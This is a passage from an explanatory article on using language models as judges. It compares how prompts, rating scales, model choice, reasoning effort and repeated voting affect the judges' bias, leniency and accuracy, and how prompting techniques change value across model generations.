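| Standard of comparison | Average of 10 or 15 human ratings | Mostly the judges' own majority verdict |

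The base prompt contains little more than the task and the output format. The short prompt adds fuller instructions and three or four examples, and the long prompt adds rules, a procedure and more examples. The models include GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as well as smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.8 27B.

### Four measures on one set of items

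Suppose people score six chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and an answer needs at least a 4 to pass. One LLM judge scores the same answers, once with each of two prompts.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge, prompt A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge, prompt B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

- **Bias** is the average difference between the judge's score and the human score, counting overrating as positive and underrating as negative. It is 0 for both prompts because the errors cancel.
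- **Mean absolute error** is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction. It is 0.67 for both prompts.
- **Leniency**, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff define it, is the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. With prompt A, the only wrong verdict is a pass for answer 2, so leniency is 100%. With prompt B, the only wrong verdict is a fail for answer 4, so leniency is 0%.
- **Switch rate** is the share of items whose verdict changes when one design choice changes. The two prompts give different verdicts on answers 2 and 4, so the switch rate is 33%.

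Both prompts get five of six verdicts right, but they make opposite mistakes. Leniency also doesn't measure how many mistakes a judge makes. A judge whose only error in 1,000 verdicts is a false pass has a leniency of 100%.

### Ratings of sentiment and toxicity

The average size of the bias across all rating combinations was 0.11 points on the 1-to-7 scale (0.07 for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity). Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider this small enough to call most of the judges reliable. But the typical error on a sentence was more than four times as large, with a mean absolute error of 0.49. A rater can have a low bias and still make large errors. TextBlob, an older rule-based program that they ran for comparison, had a bias of only 0.02 on sentiment but a mean absolute error of 1.46, compared with 0.37 for the LLM judges.

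Changing only the scale moved one judge's toxicity bias by 0.93 points. Most of that shift came from the scale centered on zero, which runs from −3 to 3. Zero suggests "neutral", which suits sentiment, but a harmless sentence should get −3 for toxicity. A judge that gives it 0 has in effect given it a 4 out of 7. Without the centered scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points, and the average shift fell from 0.19 to 0.07.

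The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, had lower errors than 1 to 7 (0.44 and 0.43, against 0.51). Rounding may explain much of the difference, because the human averages have decimals. Even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would be off by about 0.25 points on average if the human averages were spread evenly. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, in which a 0-to-5 scale that allowed fractions did well.

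Prompt detail made almost no difference on sentiment. On toxicity, the average bias fell from 0.21 with the base prompt to 0.12 with the long one, but most of this improvement came from the centered scale. On the other three scales, the average fell only from 0.14 to 0.11.

### Judgments of correctness

The judges were right on 96.5% of the correctness items on average. The prompt barely changed that figure, but it did change the kind of errors they made. The counts of false passes and false failures below are calculated from the published error totals and leniency rates, and each prompt has about 12,000 verdicts.

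| Prompt | Accuracy | False passes | False failures | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt removed 81 false passes and added 150 false failures. The measured pass rate was about 2.1 points too high with the base prompt but only 0.2 points too high with the long prompt, because its false passes and false failures nearly canceled out. The long prompt is therefore better for estimating the overall pass rate but worse for avoiding the loss of good answers.

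Most of the added false failures came from two of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Together they went from 13 false failures to 110, and their false passes did not decrease. For the other eight models, the long prompt slightly reduced total errors, from 352 to 321.

Differences between models were larger, as this selection shows. Each model gave about 3,600 verdicts.

| Judge | Accuracy | False passes | False failures | Leniency |
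|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 78 | 55 | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | 97.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet made nearly twice as many false passes. Error types differed most sharply on the 124 items where at least 90% of the judges, but not all, agreed. On these items, gpt-oss 120b was 97.2% accurate and Gemini 3.7 Flash was 96.4% accurate, but all 21 of gpt-oss's errors were false failures and all 27 of Flash's were false passes. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, so Flash's leniency may partly reflect a preference for its own model family.

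Reducing the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4% and leniency from 69.2% to 66.9%, but neither change was significant. Leniency changed more for some individual models, falling from 77.6% to 50.0% for Qwen 3.8 27B and rising from 38.6% to 50.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each of these models' percentages is based on only 49 to 70 errors, so chance may explain part of the change.

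### Why no model ranked first throughout

Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the ten models by their agreement with human ratings for each of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. Five models came first at least once for sentiment, and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 was first in four of the toxicity rankings and ninth in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale.

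This is partly because the models were very close. Their mean absolute errors on sentiment ranged only from 0.34 to 0.41, so a small change could reorder them. Models also responded differently to the same design. With the base prompt on the centered scale, Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest toxicity bias of any judge (0.76 points), but its average bias on the other three scales was the lowest of the ten (0.06). In the correctness task, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most accurate model with the base prompt (98.1%) but ninth with the long one (93.7%).

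Some weaknesses persisted when the prompt changed. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest average toxicity bias with or without the centered scale, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was very lenient with every prompt.

### Is the model the main source of variation?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model matters most in both kinds of task. The table shows the average difference between two judges that differ in only one respect. Bias is measured in points on the 1-to-7 scale.

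| What differs | Sentiment bias | Toxicity bias | Toxicity bias without −3 to 3 | Accuracy | Leniency | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | – | – | – |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.4 points | 18.1 points | 2.5% |
| Reasoning effort | – | – | – | 0.1 points | 2.3 points | 2.0% |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 points | 23.2 points | 4.1% |

The conclusion that the model matters most holds for correctness judgments overall, but the prompt affects leniency nearly as much. On the items with near agreement, the prompt changed leniency more than the model did (43.3 points versus 38.4). For toxicity ratings, the model matters most only if the centered scale is excluded, and then only by a small margin. The study reports no reruns of an unchanged judge, so the switch rates have no baseline, and the 2.0% for reasoning effort could be random variation.

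The paper also reports that changing the model reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of cases, compared with 38% to 53% for changing the prompt or scale. It describes these figures as shares of pairs, but ten models form 45 pairs, of which at most 25 (56%) can have opposite signs. The 83% must therefore be the share of groups containing at least one reversal. This makes the comparison unfair, because a group of ten models is more likely to contain a reversal than a group of three prompts or four scales.

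Different models are biased in different directions, so averaging their ratings reduces bias. Averaging the ratings of three models with the same prompt and scale reduced the average bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. When the prompts and scales could also differ, the reductions were 37% and 35%. Adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and adding more than three made little further difference. These reductions depend on the models making different errors.

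### Weaknesses in the correctness results

The long prompt adds rules, examples and a procedure together, so the study can't show which of them made the judges stricter. It also changes what the judges are asked to grade, because it tells them to check the reasoning behind a matching answer and to fail the whole response for one critical error. A judge that fails a right answer because its derivation is flawed is following the prompt, even though the study may count the verdict as a false failure.

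The labels are a larger problem. If at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an item, their majority verdict became the correct label. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so every judge was automatically scored as right on those, and any mistake they all shared went uncounted. Correcting a wrong majority label could only lower the average accuracy. People labeled the 47 items with less than 90% agreement. The judges were right only 64.4% of the time on these items, which accounted for 79% of all errors.

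The judges also received the correct answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers rather than solve a problem. That may be why lower effort did so little harm, whereas reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.6 in Subramanian's JudgeBench test, where it wasn't given the correct answer.

The study also compared only low and medium effort, so it did not test the extremes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had judges grade olympiad proofs with a reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human pass/fail decision on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both its default and high settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. The effort setting made a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B.

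### Other comparisons of prompts and models

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies across four open models and 27 languages. The choice of model explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, and the choice of strategy explained 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained 5.6%, meaning that the effect of a strategy depended partly on the model. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points out of 5 but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

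Most of the texts in that test were human-written references that deserved high scores, so the variance does not measure accuracy. In a smaller comparison with human ratings of translations, Aya's correlation with the ratings was 0.219 with translated instructions and 0.404 when the prompt assigned it an expert role. For Gemma, the translated instructions worked slightly better (0.455 versus 0.423). The four models are several generations old, but the result is a reason to be cautious about copying a prompt from one model to another.

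In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed the uncertainty in an average safety score. Differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. A further 12.4% came from the same wording affecting judges differently. Across 58 prompts and six models that scored research quality, *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) also reports that the model usually mattered more than the wording. One model, Magistral, was an exception, with much higher correlations for four of the prompts.

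Removing information from the prompt has a much larger effect than the changes above, which ask for much the same judgment in different ways. Yamauchi and colleagues found this for GPT-4o and, to a greater degree, for Llama 3.1 70B, whose correlation with human scores fell from 0.641 to 0.346 without the rubric and the reference answer. But a rubric that described only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as one that described all five.

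### What each technique gains and costs

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested several cheap changes to an LLM judge on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. For each question, the judge scored four answers from 1 to 10, and its judgment counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. Reasoning was off and the temperature was 1. Costs are relative to one GPT-5.4 call per answer.

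| Judge and technique | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| One-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 1.1× |
| Average of eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| Eight calls and a low-quality scored example | 81.7% | 5.6× |
| Eight calls and the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| Eight calls, the criterion and the example | 82.6% | 6.8× |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight calls and the criterion | 81.5% | 1.2× |
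| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight calls | 84.8% | 1.3× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight calls and the criterion | 85.8% | 1.3× |

The criterion was a sentence tailored to the type of question, such as an instruction to check that mathematical reasoning is valid. Its effect varied by model. With eight calls, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 74.9% to 79.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0% to 75.3%. The scored example raised accuracy by two percentage points with one call and by almost nothing with eight.

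Lail and Markham also tried sending the small model's uncertain answers to the large one. One version scored 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, so it did worse and cost more than eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini.

Three calls gave GPT-5.4 about 70% of the improvement that eight calls gave. But much of that improvement may come from breaking ties, which counted as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions with one call to 4.5% with eight. Choosing at random on the ties that eight calls eliminated would have gained up to 8 of the 9.8 points. A developer who needs pass/fail verdicts would therefore probably see a smaller benefit. Eight calls cost only five times as much as one because the service charged for the prompt once, but other services may charge for it on every call.

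Messing found little value in repeated calls for estimating an average over many items, where random errors on individual answers largely cancel. Such errors can easily change which of four answers wins, so repeated calls are more useful there. They don't remove a model's bias, however, which is why Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining different models.

### What to vary first

The studies by Vaugrante and Hagendorff and Lail and Markham agree that cheaper models can match expensive ones, that combining several judgments helps, and that adding more to a prompt brings modest or uneven gains. A developer with limited time could work in this order:

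1. Write a short prompt with clear criteria and, if the question has a known answer, a reference. Avoid a scale centered on zero unless the quality being judged has a neutral middle.
2. Run that prompt on two or three models from different companies, including a cheap one, and count false passes and false failures separately.
3. Try a more detailed prompt on the best one or two models, since its effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.
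4. If the judge's scores are used to choose between answers, average three calls.
5. Adjust the reasoning effort last if the judge has a reference answer, and earlier if it has to work out the answer itself.

The cheap model is worth including because it may be all the developer needs. In Grayzel's test, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human pass/fail decision on 87.5% of 200 proofs for $0.32, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 85.5% for $32.45. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. GPT-OSS-120B fell behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full set of 1,000 proofs, so 200 proofs were too few to show which of the good judges was most accurate.

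A developer who wants to test many combinations can drop the weak ones early. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) did this with 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings. It ran all of them on a ninth of the items, the best third on a third of the items, and the best ninth on the full set. With nine combinations and 450 labeled items, this method takes 1,350 verdicts instead of 4,050. The first round would use only 50 items, so the accuracy measured for a judge that is 90% accurate would have a standard error of about four points. That round can remove clearly bad combinations but may also drop a good one by chance.

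## What changed between model generations

A new model may be a better judge than the old one with any reasonable prompt, and a particular prompting technique may help it more or less than it helped the old one. These two changes are easy to confuse. If a new model without in-context examples judges as well as an old model with them, the model has improved, but examples might still help the new model just as much.

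### Did newer models become better judges?

Norman and colleagues gave all their judges the same prompt, which makes it possible to compare successive models from one company. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the benchmark labels.

| Older to newer judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.4 | 0.309 → 0.487 → 0.606 | 0.451 → 0.451 → 0.457 | 0.745 → 0.809 → 0.879 |
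| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4.1-mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 0.325 → 0.466 → 0.372 | 0.396 → 0.432 → 0.376 | 0.622 → 0.795 → 0.798 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.603 → 0.841 | 0.447 → 0.511 | 0.830 → 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.633 → 0.782 | 0.440 → 0.484 | 0.886 → 0.871 |

The larger models became much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which JudgeBench measures. On MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, the scores of OpenAI's main models barely changed in almost two years, so a developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have seen no reason to upgrade.

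OpenAI's newer small model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored below GPT-4.1-mini on both JudgeBench and MT-Bench. With only 350 pairs, the JudgeBench drop could be due to chance, but the MT-Bench drop of 0.056 is more than twice its standard error. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4-mini ran with its built-in reasoning off, and small models may depend on reasoning more than larger ones, as Qwen3.5 4B did in Subramanian's tests.

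GPT-5.4 also ran with reasoning off. That makes the comparison with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fairer, because neither has built-in reasoning, but it probably understates how much better GPT-5.4 is in normal use.

### Position and length bias

On MT-Bench, position bias rose from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

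Ties can distort this measure, so the flip rate is a useful check.

| Older to newer judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.4 | 0.078 → 0.114 | 0.181 → 0.105 |
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 0.127 → 0.137 | 0.380 → 0.196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.074 → 0.041 | 0.146 → 0.085 |

On JudgeBench, all three newer models flipped much less often, probably because they guessed less. On MT-Bench, where there may be no clearly better answer, both newer OpenAI models flipped slightly more often. Some of the increase for GPT-5.4 is random variation, since identical reruns disagreed about 6.8% of the time for GPT-5.4, compared with 4.5% for GPT-4.1.

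Norman and colleagues found very little length bias in any of their 21 judges, and conclude from this that it has fallen over the past two model generations. Their results don't show a fall, because the older models had almost no length bias either. The correlation used to measure it was 0.003 for GPT-4o and 0.002 for GPT-5.4, a difference far smaller than the sampling error of about 0.02 for 2,391 comparisons.

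The results probably differ from those in 2023 because the measure is different, so a developer worried about padding should test for it directly.

### Larger models and newer releases

Yang and colleagues compared upgrading a judge to a larger model in the same family (Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, 14B and 32B) with upgrading it to a newer release (MiniMax M2 to M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). They added two judges from other families, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for reference. All the judges used the same main prompt at a temperature of 0.1.

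| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (which answer follows the instructions) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general preferences) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (three-level scores) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

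Making the model nearly 20 times larger helped on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena but not on the other two datasets. Most of the LLMBar gain came from the first size increase, from 1.7B to 4B parameters, which raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%.

The researchers compared neighboring models with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. They ran 18 tests, and only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Both were for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine MiniMax tests was significant even before the correction.

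The MiniMax releases may still have differed in quality. If 10% of verdicts on LLMBar changed between right and wrong from one release to the next, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points, so the test would usually miss a 2-point gain. Several small gains could also add up between M2 and M2.7. These releases are versions within one generation, so the result is weak evidence about larger jumps such as the one from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4.

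The more accurate judges were also less affected by answer order. Swapping the two answers on LLMBar changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts but only 11.7% to 14.7% of those from the MiniMax models. Across the eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, accuracy and this flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when a verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

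MiniMax M2.7, the newest release, had the highest flip rate of the four, at 14.7%. Some of those flips may be noise, given how often M2.7's verdicts change on identical reruns.

### Why repeated votes added little

Yang and colleagues also tested sampling several judgments from one model at a temperature of 0.7 and taking the majority. With Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, accuracy was 46.3% with one judgment, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

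Voting helps when the judge makes different mistakes on different runs. If a judge is right 80% of the time and five votes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if the judge misreads an item the same way on every run, all five votes will be wrong.

The researchers measured this with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all the votes on an item are always right or wrong together. Their model gives each item its own probability q that a vote will be right:

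```
q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s)     where s = 1/ρ − 1
```

Here p is the judge's overall accuracy. As ρ rises, q moves toward 0 or 1 for most items, so extra votes rarely change the outcome. In the example above, a ρ of 0.7 lowers the expected accuracy of a five-vote panel from 94% to 81%, which is only one point better than a single vote.

On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3. A prediction that assumed independent votes was typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The corrected prediction was off by less than one point on both.

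Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Lail and Markham's larger gain from averaging eight scores may have come mostly from breaking ties, which are much rarer in a vote between two answers.

Models from the same generation can share errors too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had several OpenAI models look for the mistake in each of 70 records of AI agents at work. By the strictest count, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer as GPT-6.1 Sol on 47 records, as GPT-5.5 on 27 and as o3 on 8. The two GPT-6 models tended to place the mistake early, while GPT-5.5 and o3 placed it later and more often found no mistake. Agreement between Astra and Sol is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The smaller GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.5 more often than it matched Astra, so models from the same generation do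 not always judge alike.

### Testing whether a technique lost value

To find out whether a prompting technique has become less useful, a developer needs to test both the old and new models with and without it, on the same items. For example, a developer with 400 labeled items could test in-context examples by running each model on all 400 items, once with the examples and once without.

| | Without examples | With examples | Benefit |
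|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| New model | 85% | 86% | 1 point |

The benefit shrank by 5 points. To see whether chance could explain this, the developer counts the verdicts that changed between right and wrong. In the old model, examples corrected 44 verdicts and spoiled 20, so 16% of the 400 changed. In the new model, they corrected 16 and spoiled 12, so 7% changed. For a share of changed verdicts d, a benefit b and n items, the standard error of each benefit is:

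```
standard error = √((d − b²) / n)

Old model:  √((0.16 − 0.06²) / 400) = 0.0198
New model:  √((0.07 − 0.01²) / 400) = 0.0132
Difference: √(0.0198² + 0.0132²)    = 0.0238
```

The 95% interval for the difference is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.38 points, or roughly 0.3 to 9.7 points. The benefit probably shrank, but the size of the change is very uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take about 1,600 items.

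This calculation treats the two benefits as independent, although both models judged the same items. A more exact method is to calculate the difference for each item and find the standard error of those 400 values. If examples tend to help both models on the same items, the interval will be narrower.

Finding a significant benefit for one model and a nonsignificant benefit for another does not show that the two benefits differ. Here, the old model's benefit is significant (6 points, plus or minus 3.9) and the new model's is not (1 point, plus or minus 2.6). If the benefits had been 5 points and 2 points with similar margins, separate tests would still have found only the first significant, although the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

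Several details of the setup can also produce a false result:

- The "without" condition may still contain the technique. According to *Thinking Inertia* (2026), language models keep thinking when told not to. A developer who is testing chain-of-thought prompting should check the replies for written reasoning.
- A technique may only fix the output format. If examples stop an old model from returning unreadable verdicts and the new model never does so, their benefit will shrink even if neither model judges any differently. The developer should count unreadable replies separately.
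- Someone may have tuned the prompt on the old model. The new model should get the same amount of tuning, or neither should get any.
- Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made five current judges agree more with each other but not with people.

### How a ceiling on accuracy affects the comparison

The new model in the example had less room to improve. Examples reduced the old model's error rate by a fifth, from 30% to 24%. Reducing the new model's 15% error rate by a fifth would have lowered it by only 3 points. So the benefit in percentage points would have halved even if examples were equally effective on both models.

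The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, because some human labels are wrong or reflect only one of several reasonable opinions. Suppose a perfect judge would match 90% of the labels. The old model then gained 6 of a possible 20 points (30%), and the new model gained 1 of a possible 5 (20%). On this reading, the examples are still nearly as effective, and almost all of the drop comes from the new model having less room to improve.

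Estimating the ceiling is hard. Yang and colleagues compared each annotator with the others and found a kappa of 0.920 on PandaLM, well above the best judge's 0.753, so a better judge or prompt could still produce a measurable gain there. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge's kappa of 0.620 was already above the human figure of 0.562. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that combining the labels of people who disagree often makes LLM judges look as good as people or better. On items where people disagree, the labels may no longer show whether a technique helps.

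Harder items leave the new model more room to improve, but the developer has to choose them without looking at its results. If the developer kept only the 60 items that the new model got wrong without examples, adding examples would raise accuracy from 0% to 27%, because they corrected 16 of those items. The test would leave out the 12 items that the model got right without examples but wrong with them.

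### Two relevance prompts on successive models

The closest published test of this kind for LLM judges is in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026), which kept two prompts fixed while changing the model. The judges rated how relevant a passage of text was to a search query, from 0 to 3, on two sets of human-labeled items from 2019 and 2020.

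The first prompt, UMBRELA, describes the grades and gives a step-by-step procedure for choosing one. The second, EXAM, has the judge rate how well the passage answers each of a set of questions about the query, and a program converts those ratings into a grade. The earliest model in each family wrote the questions, and all the later models reused them.

The table shows how often the judge gave exactly the human grade. The last two columns show EXAM's advantage over UMBRELA in percentage points.

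| Judge | UMBRELA, 2019 | EXAM, 2019 | EXAM advantage, 2019 | EXAM advantage, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 39.0% | −16.8 | −9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.8% | 37.2% | −8.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.6% | 45.1% | +9.4 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.1% | 44.5% | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 47.9% | −10.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8% | 15.2% | −27.6 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.1% | 56.4% | +20.3 | +25.0 |
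| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.7% | 44.8% | +2.1 | +8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.6% | 52.3% | +5.7 | +10.0 |

The ranking of the two prompts reversed between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, with EXAM's advantage changing by more than 20 points on both datasets. The change was even larger among the Qwen models, where EXAM did far worse on Qwen3 than on the models before and after it. EXAM stayed ahead across the Gemini Flash generations.

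The reversal depends on the measure, however. UMBRELA's grades correlated more strongly with the human grades than EXAM's did for every judge in the table, on both datasets. For GPT-5 mini on the 2019 dataset, the correlations were 0.557 for UMBRELA and 0.366 for EXAM. Newer models seem to use the four grades differently, perhaps more strictly or more leniently, which can greatly change the number of exact matches without changing the order of the passages much. A developer would have chosen UMBRELA for ranking passages in every generation, but would have had to switch techniques to get the most accurate exact grades.

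The distinction between exact matches and correlation also matters when judging whether newer models became better judges. With UMBRELA, GPT-5 mini's exact matches on the 2019 data were 20 points below GPT-4o mini's, but its correlation fell only from 0.609 to 0.557. Gemini Flash-Lite's exact matches improved with each version under both prompts.

Yu and colleagues compared two complete methods, so their results can't show whether any single technique, such as examples or a rubric, became more or less useful. GPT-5 mini also has built-in reasoning, unlike GPT-4o mini, so the two models differ in more than age.

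Some studies include GPT-6 judges, but they compare models rather than prompting techniques. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was no better a judge than GPT-5.6 Luna. Their overall agreement with the reference verdicts was 0.58 and 0.59, respectively. Those verdicts came from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the study would not have identified a judge that was better than both.

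*PixelBench* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges of pixel art. Astra agreed with the consensus of the other human raters better than three of the ten raters did, Opus 5 better than one, and DeepSeek better than none. But Astra ran at a very high reasoning effort and Opus 5 at a low one, so the gap between them may come partly from the settings.

### Evidence from general tasks

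More studies have tested how the effects of prompting techniques change between model generations on question answering and coding than on judging. These studies are indirect evidence about judges, because a judge evaluates an existing answer.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought prompting had large benefits mainly on mathematics and logic. Reasoning models work through those tasks without being told to, so an instruction to reason step by step has the least left to add there.

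Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) ran the full comparison on code generation in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. Six models wrote Python functions with and without several techniques, three times per task. The table shows each technique's benefit in percentage points, calculated from the published counts for 195 tasks.

| Older to newer model | Two examples | Chain-of-thought prompting |
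|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | +4.3 → +1.2 | −0.5 → −0.9 |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | −2.1 → +0.9 | −1.2 → −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral Large | +3.8 → +4.8 | +3.4 → −1.5 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the way a technique's usefulness changes between generations depends on the model family. Examples became less useful for GPT and more useful for Qwen, but the differences are small for a test of this size. If 10% of tasks changed between passing and failing when the prompt changed, the 95% margin of error on each old-to-new difference would be about 6 points, which is larger than any difference in the table. The two Mistral models also differ in size, with 7 billion and 123 billion parameters, and this may matter more than their age. All six models date from before 2025.

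A technique that helps one model can harm its successor. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compares a simple chain-of-thought prompt with a stricter one that bans outside knowledge and common sense, using school mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the strict prompt and 93 with the simple one. GPT-5 solved 94.0% of 1,317 problems with the strict prompt and 96.4% with the simple one. Khan suggests that the rules that kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions made GPT-5 too literal.

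The evidence for this reversal is weak. GPT-4o's advantage rests on four problems, each model answered each problem only once per prompt, and the paper gives the GPT-5 model an identifier dated October 2024, long before GPT-5 came out. A reversal would still matter for judges because their prompts often accumulate rules written to prevent an older model's mistakes.

Newer models also differ in how they respond to the same prompting technique. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-5-Thinking on the planning task but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With that prompt, GPT-5-mini much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.

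Some of the apparent sensitivity of older models to wording came from how researchers marked the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models the same questions with 12 differently worded prompts. Under rigid automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge marked the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognized equivalent answers gave results as stable as the LLM judge's.

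Hua and colleagues varied the prompts given to the models answering the questions, but did not vary the judge's prompt or compare model generations. Individual results also changed from prompt to prompt even when the averages were stable. When people marked a sample from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 prompts for only 52% of the questions.

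## Replacing a judge with a newer version

Suppose the library chatbot's average score was 3.9 in June and 4.2 in July, and the developer switched to a newer version of the judge on July 1. The chatbot may have improved, or the new judge may be more lenient. The developer can't tell which from the two averages, even if the prompt stayed the same, because different judges produced them. Yang and colleagues call this problem *evaluator-replacement ambiguity*.

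Replacing a judge with a newer version can shift scores by a large amount. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, five pairs of older and newer judges scored the same 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000 with the same rubric.

| Older to newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
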